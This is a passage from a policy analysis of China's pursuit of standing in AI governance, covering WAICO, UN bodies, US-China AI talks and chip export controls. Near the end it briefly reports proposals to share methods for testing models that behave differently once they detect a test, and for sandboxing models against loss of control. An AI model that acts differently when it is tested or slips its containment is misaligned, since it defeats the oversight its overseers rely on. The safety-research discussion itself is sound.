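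These were direct attacks on allies, which are harsher than seeing a rival gain rank, but the study still gives a reason to expect some reaction. An ally that doubts its place may look for other partners or arm itself, and either would reduce the established power's influence. Consulting the ally can limit this loss, and so can giving it its own seat, but that enlarges the club further.

Recognition can be politically risky for leaders at home. If it works, its main benefit is a conflict that never happens, so they have no visible result to show for it, while the concession is visible at once and opponents can call it appeasement. In a review of *Ascending Order*, Ward complains that Mukherjee's theory treats states as single rational actors and so excludes domestic politics by assumption. The theory may help a government decide what to offer a rising power, but it doesn't address whether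 the government's own legislature would approve the offer.

Powell's article describes a governing faction that chooses war over a settlement because fighting improves its chances of staying in power. The same logic can apply to a quarrel short of war. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a settlement is worth 100 to a country and a continued quarrel 80. A party gets 80 per cent of the benefit if it is in office and 20 per cent if it is not. If settling gives the governing party an even chance of keeping office, it can expect half of 80 plus half of 20, which is 50. If it refuses, its share is 64 in office and 16 out of office. If refusing also raises its chance of keeping office to 80 per cent, it can expect 0.8 × 64 + 0.2 × 16, or 54.4. The party therefore gains 4.4 by refusing, even though the country loses 20.

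The example depends on the refusal being popular. Where voters don't care about a title or a committee seat, officials have much more freedom to grant it, and low-profile grants may meet no opposition. But a grant that no one in the established power notices may not impress the rising power's public either, which on Ward's theory is part of the audience it has to reach.

### Can both sides gain status?

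The usual reply to the argument that status is scarce is that states can be admired for different things. According to an essay in The Wire China, a struggle for status can be zero-sum if the rivals pursue it in the same way. If one leads in military power and another in development finance or peacekeeping, each can acknowledge the other without giving up its own claim to status. Larson and Shevchenko recommend that established powers encourage this approach, known as social creativity. In the 2019 roundtable, Xiaoyu Pu made the related argument that China's global projects do not conflict with American ones and that a larger Chinese role in global governance need not harm American interests.

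Ward replied that the difficulty lies in East Asia, where China wants to lead and the United States regards leadership as part of its own role in the world. If Washington refuses China's claim, Ward expects the resentment to make cooperation harder in other areas too. Ward is persuasive about the limits of dividing up fields. Two states can divide them only if each cares more about its own field than about the other's, and neither is likely to accept second place in the field that both see as the real test of rank.

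Ward also describes status as often indivisible, since two states cannot both be first in the same ranking. Powell's analysis suggests that even when states cannot divide a prize, there are agreements that both would prefer to fighting. They could take turns, for example, as G20 members do with the chair. But the second state has to trust the first to step down. That is much harder with regional leadership than with a one-year chairmanship, because a regional leader gains bases and alliances that it can use to stay.

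Governments can also leave their relative status vague. Beaumont, in a doctoral dissertation whose cases include American positions in arms talks with the Soviet Union between 1969 and 1980, argues that ambiguity about status is a social good worth preserving. As long as nobody publishes a ranking, two governments can each tell their citizens that they lead. The 5:5:3 naval ratio made this impossible for Japan. But ambiguity can also cause trouble later, as it did with the American-Soviet declaration of 1972. It also makes recognition less useful in bargaining, because a state that gives up weapons for higher rank will want to know exactly what rank it has received.

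## What standing in AI governance has China sought, and what has it received?

China has asked other governments for an equal part in writing the rules for AI, and in the same documents it has asked them to stop restricting its access to the technology. Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023, one day after the United States tightened its export controls on advanced chips. In it, China called for "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules" for all countries and more "representation and voice" for developing ones. China supported talks at the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI. It also opposed "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI development and the use of "technological monopolies" to disrupt supply chains.

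Since 2023, China has obtained some places at summits, some votes in the General Assembly and some role in drafting treaties, though mostly in bodies that cannot make binding decisions. These forms of standing matter to very different degrees for a state that wants equal rules.

### Summits and the United Nations

Two weeks after Xi's announcement, Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and invited China. Former prime minister Liz Truss urged Prime Minister Rishi Sunak to withdraw the invitation. Sunak answered that a serious strategy for AI had to engage all the leading AI powers, which implicitly recognised China as one of them. The Chinese vice-minister Wu Zhaohui told the summit that countries of every size had "equal rights to develop and use AI". On the first day, China joined the United States, the European Union and 26 other countries in signing the Bletchley Declaration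 on AI's risks. The next day, a smaller group that did not include China agreed on a plan for governments to help test new models.

China has since attended these summits routinely. It went to the Seoul summit in 2024 but did not sign the ministers' statement. In 2025 it signed the Paris statement, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. Both China and the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026. Each summit's host sets the agenda and the declarations are voluntary, so signing gives China little influence over what follows.

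China has had more say at the United Nations. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, which the United States drafted and China co-sponsored. In July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, which had more than 140 co-sponsors, including the United States. Drafting a resolution is a way to take part in rule-making, though a weak one, because General Assembly resolutions on such matters do not bind states. This mutual co-sponsorship was still unusual, and it did not require either government to give up anything material.

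In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two AI bodies that China had supported a month earlier in its 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members, who serve as individuals rather than as national delegates. No more than two may share a nationality, and China and the United States have two each. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

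The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is open to every UN member and first met in Geneva in July 2026. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the United States argued there that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap, open-source models as a public good that could reduce global inequality.

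China formally has equal standing with the United States in the panel and the Dialogue, but the panel only assesses evidence, and the Dialogue ends in a summary by its chairs. This equality also gives China less recognition while the US government rejects the whole process. In September 2026, Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States opposed any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

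China's most valuable vote is its veto in the UN Security Council, which is much older than any of these bodies. On 23 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the Council for shared international rules on AI. The Council can impose obligations on every UN member, but China could veto any resolution that set such rules. The American position makes such a resolution unlikely, so for now the veto protects China from rules it dislikes but doesn't help it obtain the rules it wants.

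### The groups that leave China out

Several smaller groups do much of the detailed work on AI governance, and China belongs to none of the three below.

| Group | Members | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima AI Process, begun in 2023 | The G7 countries and the European Union | Voluntary principles and a code of conduct for AI developers |
| Global Partnership on AI, merged in 2024 with the AI work of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies | OECD members and several others, including Brazil, India and Serbia | Research and policy advice based on the OECD's AI principles |
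| International network of government AI safety institutes, founded in 2024 | Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States | Shared methods for testing advanced models |

The safety institutes' network had the same ten members when it took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Absence from this network probably hurts China more than absence from the other two groups, because the members compare how they test the most capable models, and the methods they agree on could become the standard that other governments expect. Chinese institutions formed a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025, but the network had not admitted it by that December.

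China objects in principle to exclusive groups on AI. On 16 November 2026, after the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on AI, reporters asked the Chinese foreign ministry about it. Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026) reports that the spokesperson, Mao Ning, called AI the common wealth of all humanity and criticised "closed and exclusive small circles". China has defended the exclusiveness of its own rank in the Security Council, so its complaint makes more sense as an objection to being left out, and to what members can agree to withhold from outsiders, than as an objection to exclusiveness itself.

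### How China founded its own AI organisation

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, the day China published its action plan. Foreign ministry official Ma Zhaoxu said the organization would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, Outlook Business reported in *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Any willing government could join.

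No government formally announced its membership for almost a year. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where WAICO will have its permanent seat. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Including Dominica, Georgia and Tanzania, WAICO then had 37 members.

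SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists all the members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The larger members besides China are Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil, Ethiopia, Vietnam, Iran and South Africa. SESEC repeats a Chinese estimate that the 37 members have nearly half the world's population. National population figures put the share at about 40 per cent, and China accounts for more than two-fifths of that.

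No country in the G7, NATO or the European Union is a member of WAICO, and neither are India and South Korea. Several governments with good relations with Beijing also stayed out, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt. Thailand's prime minister spoke at the Shanghai conference, but Thailand is not a member. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank attracted many American allies, but it offered them contracts and a share in lending. WAICO has less to offer a country with a strong technology industry of its own.

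### What WAICO can do

WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation outside the UN system. According to SESEC, its Council makes decisions and its Secretariat carries them out. The Council can admit observers, including non-member states, and set up subsidiary bodies and working groups. WAICO had not yet settled its leadership when SESEC wrote.

Its stated priorities are training and other help for developing countries, matching countries that need AI systems with those that can supply them, and supporting the UN's work. The matching effort includes joint work on open-source software. The guidelines that Ma promised in 2025 are less prominent, and none of these priorities would require a member to change its laws.

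China has also offered material help. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, centres for applying AI in partnership with regional groups such as the African Union, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. Kazakhstan's president offered to host a regional office. Cambodia's prime minister asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power, which suggests that some members joined more for technology than for a say in governance. The organisation's objectives include "increasing access to AI technologies and services", according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from an association of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities.

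WAICO gives China the role of founder and host, with a large influence over the agenda. This could lead to a part in rule-making even if the organisation never issues a binding rule, because officials who train on Chinese systems and buy Chinese software may adopt Chinese technical standards as the easiest to use. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will bring real pluralism or, in practice, the adoption of Chinese-led standards. WAICO's leadership is still undecided, and it has no record yet to judge by.

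The standing also comes mainly from countries weaker than China. CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), a podcast page from a Tsinghua University research centre, presents WAICO as strengthening the "representation and voice" of the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. An Asian diplomat quoted by The Next Web said China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries". In Yang's study of environmental diplomacy, such deference from weaker states helped to draw China into cooperation. WAICO brings China a good deal of this deference, but the other leading AI countries have given the organisation nothing.

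### Is WAICO a parallel institution?

China's founding of WAICO partly fits the pattern of a state creating a new body because it is dissatisfied with its place in an existing one. China had complained about exclusive groups since 2023, and WAICO does some of the same work as the Global Partnership on AI, to which SESEC compares it. SESEC sees WAICO as the product of years of effort to build "an alternative governance architecture". The Next Web cites analysts who see it as a body for developing countries outside Western frameworks such as the G7 process.

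The fit is poorer if the existing institution is the United Nations. China had no grievance about its rank there, since it holds a veto and its own AI resolution had passed without opposition. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) stresses that WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Guterres attended the signing, so he is unlikely to have seen it as an attack on the UN's own panel and Dialogue. Some WAICO members also belong to the Western groups. Kenya is in the safety institutes' network, and Brazil, Serbia and Senegal have belonged to the Global Partnership, so their governments evidently did not think they had to choose.

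It is also unclear whether exclusion caused China to found WAICO. A seat in the safety institutes' network would have let Chinese experts compare testing methods, but not given China a headquarters, a large bloc of supporters or a market for its AI companies. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, describes WAICO as a response to the Global South's wish to bridge the "digital and intelligent divide". That is an official justification, but the need is real, and meeting it also serves Chinese exporters. As with the infrastructure bank, China would probably have wanted its own organisation even if others had admitted it to theirs, but exclusion made it easier to justify one to other governments.

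### Talks with the United States

Through WAICO, China can lead other countries on AI, but only the United States can treat China as a joint leader. Officials from the two countries had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the leaders agreed to start a new government dialogue on AI, but the two sides described it differently. Chinese spokesperson Guo Jiakun presented it as a meeting of equals, saying that China and the United States should work together as "two major AI powers" (Geopolitechs, *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented it as a meeting between a leader and its closest follower, saying that the talks were possible because the United States was "in the lead"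 (CNBC, *U.S. can hold AI talks with China*, 2026). Both sides could agree to meet because neither had to accept the other's description.

The first session took place in September. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), it was part of a round of trade consultations in the United States led by Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. The officials responsible for the AI talks were therefore also bargaining over tariffs. The United States proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security.

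Xi then made his state visit to Washington. The Chinese foreign ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House announced both but called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and said both sides had agreed to use it. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Neither government has said what counts as an incident, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is also unclear what each would have to tell the other.

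The Chinese text bases the whole relationship on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". In Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), a report for Japanese readers, the last word becomes *taitō*, or "equal footing". An American official can take reciprocity to mean matching tariff cuts, while an audience in Asia hears a claim to equal rank. This ambiguity probably made the phrase easier to agree on, but it could cause trouble later, as different readings of "equality" did between Washington and Moscow after 1972.

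The dialogue makes China an equal partner in form, since it has only two members and neither can outvote the other or set the agenda alone. But the Trump administration has ruled out making rules jointly with China for anyone else. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump said before the summit that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control.

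According to Roytburg, Xi's main requests in Washington also included a material one, looser chip controls. The day before the summit, Pakistan's foreign minister warned the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan is a founding member of WAICO, so China's supporters had already begun to back the claim for access to technology as well as the claim for a voice.

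### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. This would go further than an emergency line, because China could discuss with Washington some of the topics that the safety institutes' network discusses without China. It would still be much less than agreeing on common tests, and Bessent added that the two countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences.

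Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies that China was hosting. Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, as Trump had welcomed him in September. It was the first time Xi had greeted a foreign leader at the airport since taking power in 2012, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened the chip restrictions again.

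The main result on AI, known from the American side, was an agreement between Trump and Xi on human involvement in military decisions. Bessent told CNBC about it the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing its scope in two ways. In one sentence, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes, and in another, only in launching a "major military operation". The difference is large, because armed forces already use software to choose targets and intercept missiles in operations that few would call major.

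Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) contains only a broader statement from Xi that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". According to the article, they will also draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. If Bessent's account is accurate, the military understanding goes further than the Biden-Xi agreement on nuclear weapons. But it has no agreed text or means of checking compliance, so it is closer to a shared statement of principle than to arms control.

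It is nonetheless the closest China has come to making a rule with the United States about AI. The subject suits an agreement between equals because the limit would apply to both armed forces, unlike an export control, which one government imposes on the other. It gave China no technology. Trump left little room for such rules when he told the Pacific leaders the same day that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

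At the Washington summit, the two governments promised another exchange under the dialogue in November. Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, but neither government appears to have announced a separate session by 5 December. The analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) valued the September agreements mainly for their working groups, which could keep disputes from escalating, so the agreements would lose most of that value if officials do not meet.

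The leaders have another chance at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has said Xi will attend (Interfax, *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде*, 2026). The G20 includes most of the countries that lead in AI, and China has been a full member from the start. But the United States, as host, has asked the group not to govern AI. Patrick's *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (2026) reports that the United States also cut back the rest of the agenda, and that sources expected the summit to serve largely as a setting for the two presidents to meet. Xi would have Trump's attention, but at a summit with very little to decide about AI.

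## Could standing in AI governance replace access to frontier technology?

By late November 2026, China had a formal AI dialogue with the United States and its own AI organisation in Shanghai, but it still could not buy the best American chips. This arrangement could last if China accepts standing in AI governance as a substitute for technology, but if it wants standing mainly as a way to get technology, it will keep pressing for chips regardless of its standing.

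### What each offer would buy

Frontier AI technology means the most capable models, their trained parameters (weights), and the methods and advanced chips used to build and run them. A copy of a model's weights would give China a finished system at once. Chips would let Chinese companies train their own models and run more copies of them, though newer chips would soon outperform the ones they had.

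The public dispute is mostly about chips. The United States has blocked exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since 2022, as Ganglani recounts in *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (2026). In January 2026 it made a partial exception for the H200, an older Nvidia chip. Officials' default had been to refuse a licence to sell it to China, but now they consider each application on its merits.

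The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, set out the conditions in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). An independent American laboratory must check each shipment, usually by testing a sample, and the buyer must keep out unauthorised remote users. Shipments of any one chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to US customers. The Bureau cited the need to maintain American "technological superiority". Even the access China can buy is therefore meant to keep it behind, and the rule puts this lower position in writing, as did the naval ratio Japan accepted in 1922.

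Standing in AI governance would give China a say in which AI failures count as incidents, how governments test models and which technical standards companies follow, but it would not help a Chinese company train a larger model.

The United States has asked for fairly little in return so far. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the talks to cover prompt alerts about serious incidents, pre-release checks on advanced systems, and human authority over consequential decisions. China's public summary did not mention the last two.

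A government that reports an incident admits a failure and may reveal what its models can do. The same article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria for sending and answering alerts, one side could mistake a technical fault for an attack. Testing before release requires more than reporting does, because it delays a product and lets the testers learn about the model.

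Limits on development would require the most from China, because it would have to give up some capability. Bessent's agenda did not include them. If both countries froze development while American controls kept China behind, China's lower position would also become permanent.

### The case for substitution

No government has formally offered China a role in AI governance in place of chips, so the case for such a bargain is largely inferred from theories of status. The argument starts from the fact that granting China standing would not give away any technical lead. It would also be easier to reverse, since the United States could leave a joint committee but could not recall chips it had shipped.

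China also builds its own models and chips, so it may not need American technology enough to insist on access to it. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals by about 3 per cent on benchmark scores in October, down from 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics argued that Chinese developers can influence the world market without matching American companies at every point.

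If Chinese models are that close, Beijing can train its own models but still depends on other governments to recognize it as a joint author of the rules.

But a benchmark measures only how well a model answers, and the number of copies a country can run depends on its chips. Bessent said on 20 November that China was probably "many years behind" in building its own chips and related technology, AsiaOne reports. He had an interest in saying so, since he was defending the administration's controls. Still, his claim and the benchmark scores could both be accurate, in which case China would need foreign chips more than those scores suggest.

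The best argument for substitution is that shared rules need China's consent. The United States can refuse to sell chips on its own, but it cannot make a Chinese developer report an incident or test a model before release. Chinese companies publish the weights of models such as Qwen and DeepSeek for anyone to download, so safety rules that covered only American companies would miss systems in use around the world. In the same interview, Bessent called Chinese models used in cyberattacks "dangerous". The United States therefore wants something that only China can provide, and it could offer standing in return without strengthening China's army or economy.

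Rohan Mukherjee's theory suggests that China might agree to a rule that both governments had written and that bound American and Chinese developers equally, because it would treat China as an equal even if export controls remained. Agreement is more plausible on a rule requiring incident reports than on one limiting development, since a reporting rule would leave China free to catch up.

### The case against it

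A seat in AI governance cannot provide the military and economic benefits of advanced AI, which American politicians cite when they argue for export controls. In 2025 John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, objected to selling chips that China could use to train AI models to "power its military", as Tang reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (2025). Chinese leaders can infer from such objections that the technology is worth having.

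They may also want protection against a breakthrough that only the United States possesses. He and colleagues expect peaceful change between the two countries, but say that a foolproof offensive capability held by one great power or coalition could upset their forecast. They consider this unlikely in the near term because advanced technologies spread quickly. A cautious government might still want protection, which a place on a standards committee would not provide.

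Official and semi-official Chinese statements combine demands for a voice in AI governance with demands for technology. China's 2023 initiative combined a call for equal rules with opposition to technological monopolies, and Xi Jinping asked for looser chip controls during his visit to Washington in September 2026. A Chinese research institute, in an analysis summarised by China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, likewise links the sovereign equality of states to freely shared models and open supply chains, and contrasts this approach with American export controls. These are bargaining positions, so they do not prove that China would refuse one without the other, but they give no sign that Beijing regards a voice in governance as a substitute for access to chips.

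China can also create standing for itself, as it did by founding WAICO. The United States can still offer China recognition as an equal from the leading AI power, which WAICO cannot provide. But because China has other sources of recognition, the United States cannot demand much in return.

China can use its control of rare earths to put pressure on other countries. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export several rare-earth materials that chipmakers and car factories need, and the resulting shortages threatened production in the United States and Europe, according to Ganglani. ECIPE, a Brussels think tank, interprets the American decision that July to allow sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China as part of an exchange in which China eased its rare-earth restrictions. If so, China got access by trading one material advantage for another, and it may see no reason to accept a seat on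 a governance committee instead.

These objections mainly weaken the idea that China would limit its own development in return for standing. China could still plausibly exchange incident reports or testing methods for standing, because it would give up little by sharing them.

### Why Beijing turned away the H20

Washington offered China capability without respect when it allowed sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to stay within American export limits. The Trump administration had blocked its sale to China in April 2025 but reversed the decision in July.

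On 15 July Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the reversal on CNBC. He said the United States did not sell China its best, second-best or even third-best chips, and that it wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack". Tom's Hardware notes that "addicted" has particular cultural weight in China, where people remember Britain's nineteenth-century wars over the opium trade.

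The *Financial Times* reported in August that some senior Chinese leaders had found these remarks "insulting" and that regulators had then looked for ways to keep companies from buying the chip. Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips* describes two informal notices. The Cyberspace Administration of China told large companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba to stop new H20 orders until it had finished a security review. The National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency, asked companies not to buy any Nvidia chips.

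Several news organisations reported that Beijing discouraged purchases, so that claim is well supported, but the claim that Chinese leaders felt insulted depends on the newspaper's account of private decisions. In public, Chinese regulators complained about security. On 31 July the cyberspace agency summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had a "back door" that would let someone track it or switch it off from abroad. Nvidia said it did not.

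The worry about security was at least partly sincere. In May, before Lutnick spoke, two members of Congress had introduced a bill that would require devices in advanced chips to detect smuggling, and the Chinese regulators mentioned such proposals. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that the official guidance was strongest for government and national security work. Fear of back doors would explain that emphasis better than offense would, because a government that was only offended would have less reason to distinguish between users.

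But the wish to build a domestic industry, not security, explains why the planning agency discouraged purchases of every Nvidia chip. MLex's *China presses tech giants to cut back on Nvidia chips* (2025) describes the pressure as part of a shift towards Chinese suppliers. A week later Nikkei Asia reported that Chinese cities were aiming for 70 per cent self-sufficiency in AI chips, according to a Hoover Institution news digest. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* argues that American controls had accelerated China's drive for self-reliance since 2022, and that this drive was incompatible with an American plan to keep China dependent.

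Lutnick's remark makes the motives hard to separate, because it was both an insult and a description of a plan to hold back Chinese chipmakers. Even a Chinese official indifferent to national dignity would have had a reason to discourage purchases of the H20 after hearing it. ThePrint's *China doesn't trust Nvidia chips* reports that some Chinese analysts had already called the chip a trap to prolong dependence, on other grounds.

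Beijing's handling of the better H200 a year later helps to clarify this. Donald Trump cleared the chip's sale to China in December 2025. In July 2026 Chinese officials told leading AI companies that they could buy limited numbers, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, if they explained how many they needed and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said that Beijing wanted to ease a shortage of computing power for training models but had not given up on self-sufficiency. The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August, under import licences that China granted case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company had to keep most of its American-licensed allowance outside the mainland.

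Beijing thus rationed the H200 too, and relaxed its limits when its companies needed the chips. Concern for self-reliance and security explains this better than anger does. The insult was probably not the main cause of Beijing's response to the H20, but it may have made that response faster or harsher, as Steven Ward's theory would suggest, since it gave advocates of self-reliance a new argument.

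China's refusal of the H20 is poor evidence that a state will choose dignity over technology. The chip was weak, Beijing expected to gain a stronger industry by refusing it, and nobody offered China recognition in exchange. A safer inference is that a rival can take an offer of second-rate technology as a slight to its rank, so an established power that sells it old chips may win less goodwill than it expects.

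### Tighter controls and a warm summit

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department extended its controls to the chips that Chinese companies rent. Exporters already needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if it operated elsewhere, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had reminded them in guidance in May. But until the November rule, a Chinese company could rent time on someone else's chips in a third country such as Malaysia.

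ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies from China and certain other countries must now identify their end users. Operators need a licence to offer Chinese clients large amounts of computing power. Exporters also need new licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department thinks buyers are especially likely to divert them. Companies with sales already under way have 90 days to obtain the licences, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The rule followed allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, had diverted Nvidia chips to China.

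China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction" the next day and threatened countermeasures. Xi nonetheless received Trump warmly, and the Chinese account of their talks included a promise of more cooperation on AI. The meeting produced no new agreement on advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

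These events show that China will talk about AI, and by Bessent's account will agree on a principle about military decisions, while the United States is reducing China's access to chips. Beijing does not make that access a condition for talks, so Washington does not have to choose between controls and dialogue.

It is unclear whether China accepted the dialogue in place of chips, because it had other reasons to go ahead with the meeting. The rule was three days old when the leaders met, and cancelling would have spoiled the summit China was hosting for leaders from across the Pacific region. The two countries also had to decide whether to extend a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027.

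Chinese leaders may have been friendly because they wanted the technology. In China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, said that China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls" and that Trump was Xi's best option for doing so. Trump gave this view some support when he suggested that Lutnick might have delayed the restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. If he was right, good relations had already given China some extra months of access.

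After the summit Bessent said the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy, because Trump had taken a "very firm line". This suggests that China, or companies selling to it, had wanted a better one. Bessent also pointed to a "paucity of orders" for the H200, which could mean that China no longer cares much about American chips.

The licensing figures make it doubtful that standing in AI governance could replace access to frontier technology. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Nvidia and AMD had applied to sell more than 3.4 million. Yet in July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that shipments were "trivial", as Quaggin reports in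 *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026).

Beijing's reported ceiling of 200,000 chips was less than a quarter of the number Washington had approved. The two figures aren't exactly comparable, because the approvals include AMD chips and Chinese-owned companies abroad. But companies in China could not freely order the chips they had American permission to buy, and by mid-November Nvidia had stopped shipping them. The number of orders therefore reflects both governments' restrictions more than what Chinese companies want. It also doesn't measure demand for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which China cannot legally import from the United States but may still want even if it turns down less advanced ones.

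### Sharing safety methods or benefits

A third possibility is to combine standing with limited technical help. At a Brookings Institution discussion in October 2026, Kyle Chan proposed "selective sharing", in which the two governments would start by exchanging limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, and gradually share more. They would not first have to negotiate a full list of what each must disclose.

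Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested technical exchanges on safety. Researchers could compare how they judge whether people might lose control of a system and how they test a model that behaves differently once it detects a test. They could also discuss how to build a sandbox, a closed computing environment that keeps a model from affecting anything outside it. Sheehan thought the best near-term result would be "short of cooperation" but better than unrestrained competition. These exchanges would not require either side to accept binding limits.

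James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, was more cautious. He thought arms control was the wrong model for now because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations. He saw more promise in standards, principles and guidelines. All three were discussing how to make talks useful, and China Daily does not quote any of them saying that safety exchanges would reduce China's demand for chips.

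Sharing safety methods is unusual in that the giver also benefits when the other side uses them. Americans are safer if a Chinese laboratory can keep a dangerous model inside its sandbox. But a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to a business or an army. Methods for containing a model are probably safer to share than methods for training one.

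Countries could also share some of AI's benefits. The Chinese institute that China Policy summarises lists research on climate and public health, and help for developing countries, among six areas where cooperation remains feasible. A joint US-Chinese programme in Africa or Southeast Asia would suit China's view of its rank better than American aid to China would, because both countries would be donors.

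Renting computing power to China would be a larger benefit. The supplier can monitor how the customer uses it and can cut it off, as with the reactor fuel that India received under inspection after 2008. The November rule restricts such rentals because American officials fear that Chinese companies use rented chips to train their best models. Washington could more safely share finished results, such as medical findings or weather forecasts, but these would be least useful to a government that wants to build frontier models itself.

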